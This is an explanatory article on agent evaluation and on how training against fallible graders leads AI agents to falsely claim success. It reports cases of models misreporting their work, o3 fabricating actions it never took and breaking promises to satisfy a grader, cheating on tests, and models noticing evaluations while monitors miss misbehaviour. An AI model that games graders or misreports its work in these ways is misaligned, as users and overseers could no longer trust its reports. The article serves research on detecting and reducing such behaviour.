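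Before the reviews begin, the evaluator should decide how to treat runs that involve cheating and tell the reviewers. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR's estimate ranged from 11 hours to over 270 hours depending on this choice alone. If the evaluator reports only one treatment, it should also give the number of affected runs so that readers can recalculate the result.

An evaluation report should say who judged the work, how the evaluator recruited them, whether they had a stake in the result and how often they agreed. It should also say what they saw, since a reviewer who sees only the closing message can't find details it leaves out, such as a store credit. Reviewers preferably shouldn't know the automatic verdict, because it might influence theirs. For a model judge, Arawjo asks for the exact version, prompt and settings. If the results are corrected for the judge's errors, Fiedler asks for its sensitivity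 and specificity, and the source of the labels used to estimate them.

Finally, the report needs to give an interval and state what it covers. If the 1,000 runs are ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, they contain less information than 1,000 separate tasks, so the simple formula will usually make the interval too narrow. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* handles a similar problem by calculating its intervals from resamples of whole papers instead of individual pairs.

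For the refund agent, a short report could read:

The agent attempted 1,000 different refund tasks once each. We counted crashes and runs that skipped the identity check as failures. The database check passed 70% of runs. Two support specialists with no stake in the result reviewed 100 passes and 50 fails, chosen at random. They saw the transcript and the customer's account, but not the database check's result. We estimate that 43% of runs succeeded (95% interval 36–50%), 27 percentage points below the database check's figure. The interval accounts for the random choice of runs to review, but not for differences between reviewers.

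## How training produces false claims of success and how it can reduce them

The shop needed 150 human reviews to estimate its agent's success rate. Training an agent by reinforcement learning can take millions of scored runs, so developers usually score them with a *grader*, a program or model that gives each run a reward. Training then makes the behaviour in high-reward runs more likely, even if it earned the reward only by misleading the grader.

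### When a false report earns more than an honest one

Suppose the shop's grader reads the closing message of each practice run and gives a reward of 1 if the refund seems to have worked and 0 otherwise. Some refunds are too hard for the agent. It gets 0 if it admits this, but an average of 0.3 if it writes a convincing report of success, because the grader detects the falsehood 70% of the time. So training will favour false reports on these refunds, even though the grader is usually right and nobody at the shop wants this.

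More generally, let c be the chance that the grader catches a false report, f the penalty when it does, and a the reward for admitting failure. A false report earns (1 − c) − cf on average, so honesty pays only if

a > 1 − c − cf.

| Chance of catching a false report | Admissions must earn more than (no penalty) | Penalty must exceed (admissions earn 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
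| 70% | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.11 |

A generous reward for admitting failure can teach an agent to give up. Suppose a completed refund earns 1, an admitted failure earns a, and the agent has a chance p of completing the refund. If it honestly admits its failures, trying earns an average of p(1 − a) more than giving up at once. With p at 20%, that difference is 0.18 when a is 0.1, but only 0.04 when a is 0.8, and a small penalty for long runs could outweigh it. Large penalties for false reports also punish the agent when it had good reason to think the refund had worked.

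A habit of falsely claiming success must also carry over from training to ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), its report on testing Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (two versions of one model), describes something similar with a different habit, guessing passwords. A few training tasks opened on a login screen but gave the model no password, which rewarded guessing common ones such as "admin123". Anthropic then tested its models in environments that had not shown this flaw in training, and Mythos 5.1 tried to guess credentials in every run. Every other Claude model tested did the same, so there was no comparison model for judging how much the flawed tasks had contributed.

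### Apparent-success-seeking

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that training has given current models a general tendency to make their work look successful, which he calls *apparent-success-seeking*. He bases his account mostly on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which he often left to work alone for long periods on large projects that no simple program could score.

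In one case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can pause one operation while others continue, and to let users interrupt the program. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program still used the old ones, and users couldn't interrupt it. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

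Another agent ran a script to set up new computers, received error messages, and reported that the task was done. A third merged several solutions to an optimization problem without mentioning that one of them worked by cheating, though it confirmed this as soon as Greenblatt asked. To stop agents from quitting early, he let them exit only after they output a sentence saying they had completed a checklist. They sometimes output the sentence without completing the checklist.

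Greenblatt thinks the main cause of these false claims is poor grading of hard-to-check tasks during training. The claims were most common on such tasks, and agents tended to skip the parts they were likely to get wrong and that a program couldn't easily check. He suspects a mix of learned habits and motivated reasoning, and doesn't think the models were pursuing a coherent hidden goal or deliberately sabotaging his work. The models' quick admissions support this view, since a model hiding a plan would have had reason to keep lying.

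Greenblatt's account is one expert's experience with tasks chosen for their difficulty, and he could not inspect how Anthropic had trained the models. He acknowledges that his use was unusual and that some of the failures may have been honest mistakes.

For the following year, he gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and about a 45% chance that it would almost completely disappear. These predictions concern tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He thought similar behaviour would very likely persist on work that even experts struggle to check.

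### Rival explanations

An agent may not know that it has failed. In the tests by Luo and colleagues, agents' own checks missed about 39% of their wrong solutions. But this is a poor explanation when an agent claims to have read files it never opened, because its transcript shows which files it opened. It also doesn't fit well with the quick admissions Greenblatt got when he asked directly, though the question may have prompted the model to check for the first time. He notes that models sometimes treat a request to look for problems as a hint that problems exist.

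Limits on the length of training runs may also teach agents to stop early. If a run that exceeds the limit gets no reward, an agent does better to finish before the limit with a plausible report. Opus 4.5 could handle 200,000 tokens at once, and Greenblatt often saw it finish just before reaching that limit. Opus 4.6 could handle a million, but tended to stop at around 500,000 to 700,000. Such limits could explain why an agent stops early, but not why its report leaves out the unfinished parts.

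A third possibility is that an agent learns the wrong goal even from a grader that makes no mistakes. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end during training. Similarly, if every rewarded run ends with both a finished task and a report of success, the agent can't learn which of the two earned the reward, and it may still report success on a task it can't finish.

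An agent may claim success falsely because the grader rewarded false claims in training, in which case developers need a better grader. Another possible cause is that the agent always finished the training tasks it claimed to finish, so training never distinguished doing a task from claiming to have done it. Developers would then need to add tasks where a claim of success could be false. Training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure addresses both problems, so its success wouldn't reveal which one was responsible. An experiment could separate them by training an agent with a perfect grader on tasks it can always finish, then giving it impossible ones.

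### The case of o3

OpenAI's model o3 is the best-known example of these false claims. In 2025, Transluce investigated a pre-release version and found that it claimed to have run Python code on a laptop, although it had no tool for running code. When users questioned such claims, o3 often defended them. Transluce suggested several causes. One was that training rewarded correct final answers. Another was that o3 couldn't see its reasoning from earlier turns, so it made up an account when a user asked how it had reached an answer.

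In its system card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledges that o3 sometimes claimed actions it hadn't taken or tasks it hadn't completed. It explains that reinforcement learning can teach models to be overconfident, to cheat or to trick fallible graders, because doing so earns a high reward when it succeeds. Some deception may also come from the text that models learn from before reinforcement learning begins.

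OpenAI had access to o3's training, so its explanation deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. Still, OpenAI didn't report an experiment that changed only the grader, or estimate how many of the false claims came from each cause. Even if o3's graders had been perfect, the missing reasoning could explain why it invented an account when questioned later, but not why it made a false claim in the same turn as the work.

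### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether o3's behaviour came to depend more on what it believed its grader rewarded as training progressed. They used four checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, from a reinforcement learning run that aimed to improve its capabilities and included no safety training.

The researchers taught the model the grader's preferences by fine-tuning copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, because stating the preferences in a prompt might have made the model suspect a test. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks at any cost and an OpenAI leadership that insists on honesty. For another copy, the researchers swapped the two preferences. The grader and the leadership always wanted opposite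 things, so a model that followed the grader couldn't be doing so because it assumed the leadership agreed.

Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards completion | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
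| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the model believed that the grader rewarded completion, this belief multiplied the odds that it would break a promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by about 68 at the late one. In one late run, the model recalled that the leadership objected to broken promises, reasoned that it would fail the grader's tests if it kept its promise, and then broke it without telling the user.

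Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern when the model could succeed only by falsifying a report. They also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints followed the grader more often when it conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or an invented EU law. Results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so later checkpoints weren't simply more responsive to the invented documents. The trend towards the grader was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two.

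This is good evidence that the model came to depend more on the grader during this training run, but it doesn't show that the graders were bad. A model could learn to follow even a perfect grader, because doing so earns the same reward as following the developers whenever the two agree. The study also didn't compare this run with a second o3 run that used better graders, and it tested broken promises and falsified reports rather than ordinary claims of completion.

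Højmark and colleagues have more direct causal evidence from two other models, which Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests for reward. In a test of coding style, this training raised gpt-oss-120b's average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points, and Kimi K2.5's from 2 to 15. Training that rewards cheating can therefore make a model more responsive to its grader on matters unrelated to cheating, though the increase differed greatly between the two models.

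Anthropic's results suggest that reasoning about graders doesn't always increase during training. Mythos 5.1 already mentioned a grader in most of its long coding runs at the start of reinforcement learning, even when the prompt hadn't mentioned one, and the rate stayed roughly constant. Anthropic believes that the model didn't exploit the grader in most of these cases. Counting these mentions is therefore a poor substitute for the kind of experiment that Højmark and colleagues ran.

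### Rewarding an honest admission of failure

When it trained GPT-5, OpenAI included tasks that the model could not fully complete, and rewarded it for saying so. Some coding tasks lacked necessary hardware or network access, or were far too large. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled the tools or removed an image that the user was asking about. It then compared the reasoning version of GPT-5 with o3:

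| Deceptive responses | o3 | GPT-5 | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47% | 17% | 64% |
| Browsing with broken tools | 61% | 11% | 82% |
| Questions about a missing image | 87% | 9% | 90% |
| Sample of real conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |

The first three tests closely resemble the training tasks, so the last row is a better guide to ordinary use. Its figures come from a monitor that read the models' reasoning. On an internal dataset, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive ones. The 81% may not hold in real conversations, where deception is probably rarer. The two models also differed in many other ways, so the special training may not have caused all of the improvement.

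The improvement didn't extend to every kind of deception. In Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, one test gave the models a goal that could lead them to report a false value. GPT-5 reported a false value in 3% of runs, and o3 never did. When the prompt emphasized the goal more strongly, the rates were 21% for GPT-5 and 1% for o3. o3 was still more deceptive on average across Apollo's tests.

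New forms of deception can also appear in later models. In its system card for GPT-5.4, OpenAI added tests for two behaviours it had found in GPT-5.1. GPT-5.1 sometimes asked users for unnecessary confirmations, and sometimes used its calculator tool to avoid citing sources.

### Confessions

Developers can train an agent to write a second report, for which honesty is the only goal, so that they don't have to rely on its main one. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) presents an early version of this method. After answering, a version of GPT-5 wrote a "confession" in which it listed the instructions it should have followed, assessed whether it had followed them, and noted any doubts.

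OpenAI scored the confession separately from the answer. OpenAI, quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI prompts AI models to 'confess' when they cheat*, says that honestly admitting to a hacked test or a broken instruction increases the model's reward. Under this scheme, the refund agent could still get full reward for its cheerful closing message, but it would get more by confessing that it had left the refund's destination blank. This removes a reason to hide the fault, but the agent still has the same reason to commit it.

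*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the results of five tests for hallucinations, which are statements a model has made up:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not hallucinate | 11.0% | 42.2% |

The published figures add up to only 95.3%. They imply that the model admitted about 93% of its hallucinations, and that about 22% of its confessions were false alarms. A reviewer could therefore use confessions to decide which answers to check, but the model still hallucinated in at least 42% of cases.

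A model's confession also can't include mistakes the model hasn't detected. Many of agents' false claims of success probably come from such mistakes, and the hallucination tests don't show how well confessions would work for the rest. The method also needs a grader that can tell whether a confession is honest. If that grader often misses undisclosed faults, a model could again get more reward for leaving a fault out than for admitting it.

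### Graders that inspect the transcript

A grader that reads the transcript can compare the agent's report with what the agent did. FaithDetector, the model judge that Yang and colleagues built for coding sessions, caught 87% of unfaithful claims. If a grader did equally well during training, a false report would earn only 0.13 on average, and a modest reward for admitting failure would make honesty the better choice. But they tested FaithDetector on finished sessions and didn't train an agent with it. Training a model against a detector can teach it to hide false claims better instead of to stop making them.

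Greenblatt's model reviewers did better when he told them to distrust the agent's write-up and described the type of cheating to look for. Otherwise they sometimes accepted the write-up, and runs in which the agent cheated could look better than honest runs that achieved more. Together, the prompts and reviewers he tailored to the problem solved about 80% of one aspect of it and 50% of another.

He also noticed that reviewers seemed to judge a project less accurately when its agents had used regular reviews to decide what to work on. No training was involved, so this would be a Goodhart effect from repeated revision alone.

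For some problems, fixing the training task is simpler than detecting the behaviour it rewards. For example, Anthropic removed tasks that had login screens but no passwords from later training runs.

### Do newer models make fewer false claims?

Developers' own tests show a clear improvement since o3. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 less often falsely claims to have completed tasks than Anthropic's previous models did. In a test from Anthropic's system card, cited by the consultancy Digital Applied (2026), 4.6% of the earlier Claude Fable 5's summaries of coding work were dishonest, compared with 65.2% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

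OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI staff. Each model wrote a new final turn for each task, while another model simulated the tools. A monitor flagged minor misbehaviour, the category that includes most overclaims, in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. It also flagged Astra less often than Sol for deception and for concealed uncertainty.

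These figures cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so neither measures false completion claims alone. The monitor also relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. Some of the drop may therefore reflect misbehaviour that the monitor missed. Astra's reasoning also showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol.

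Outside tests, including the multi-step programming projects by Zeng and colleagues, show that false claims are still common on long or tedious tasks. On OverclaimBench, Fable 5 explicitly overclaimed in 39% of runs, and the three GPT-5.6 models were misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete runs. These results don't contradict the developers' figures, because the tasks and definitions differ, but they show that a figure like 4.6% is a poor guide to how often the same model will overclaim when reviewing hundreds of files.

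Other outside results are more encouraging. Gray Swan found low cheating rates for recent OpenAI and Anthropic models. In a simulated research task run by Apollo Research, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Apollo doesn't consider Astra's low rates substantial evidence of good behaviour, because it had little time for testing and Astra mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on its reasoning setting.

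Greenblatt suggests another reason users may see less improvement than system cards show. Misleading reports are most common on tasks near the limit of a model's ability, and people give better models harder tasks. A test with fixed tasks can therefore show steady progress while someone who moves on to harder work sees little change. His predictions run until April 2027, and a fair test of them would need tasks as hard for the newest models as his were for Opus 4.5 and 4.6.
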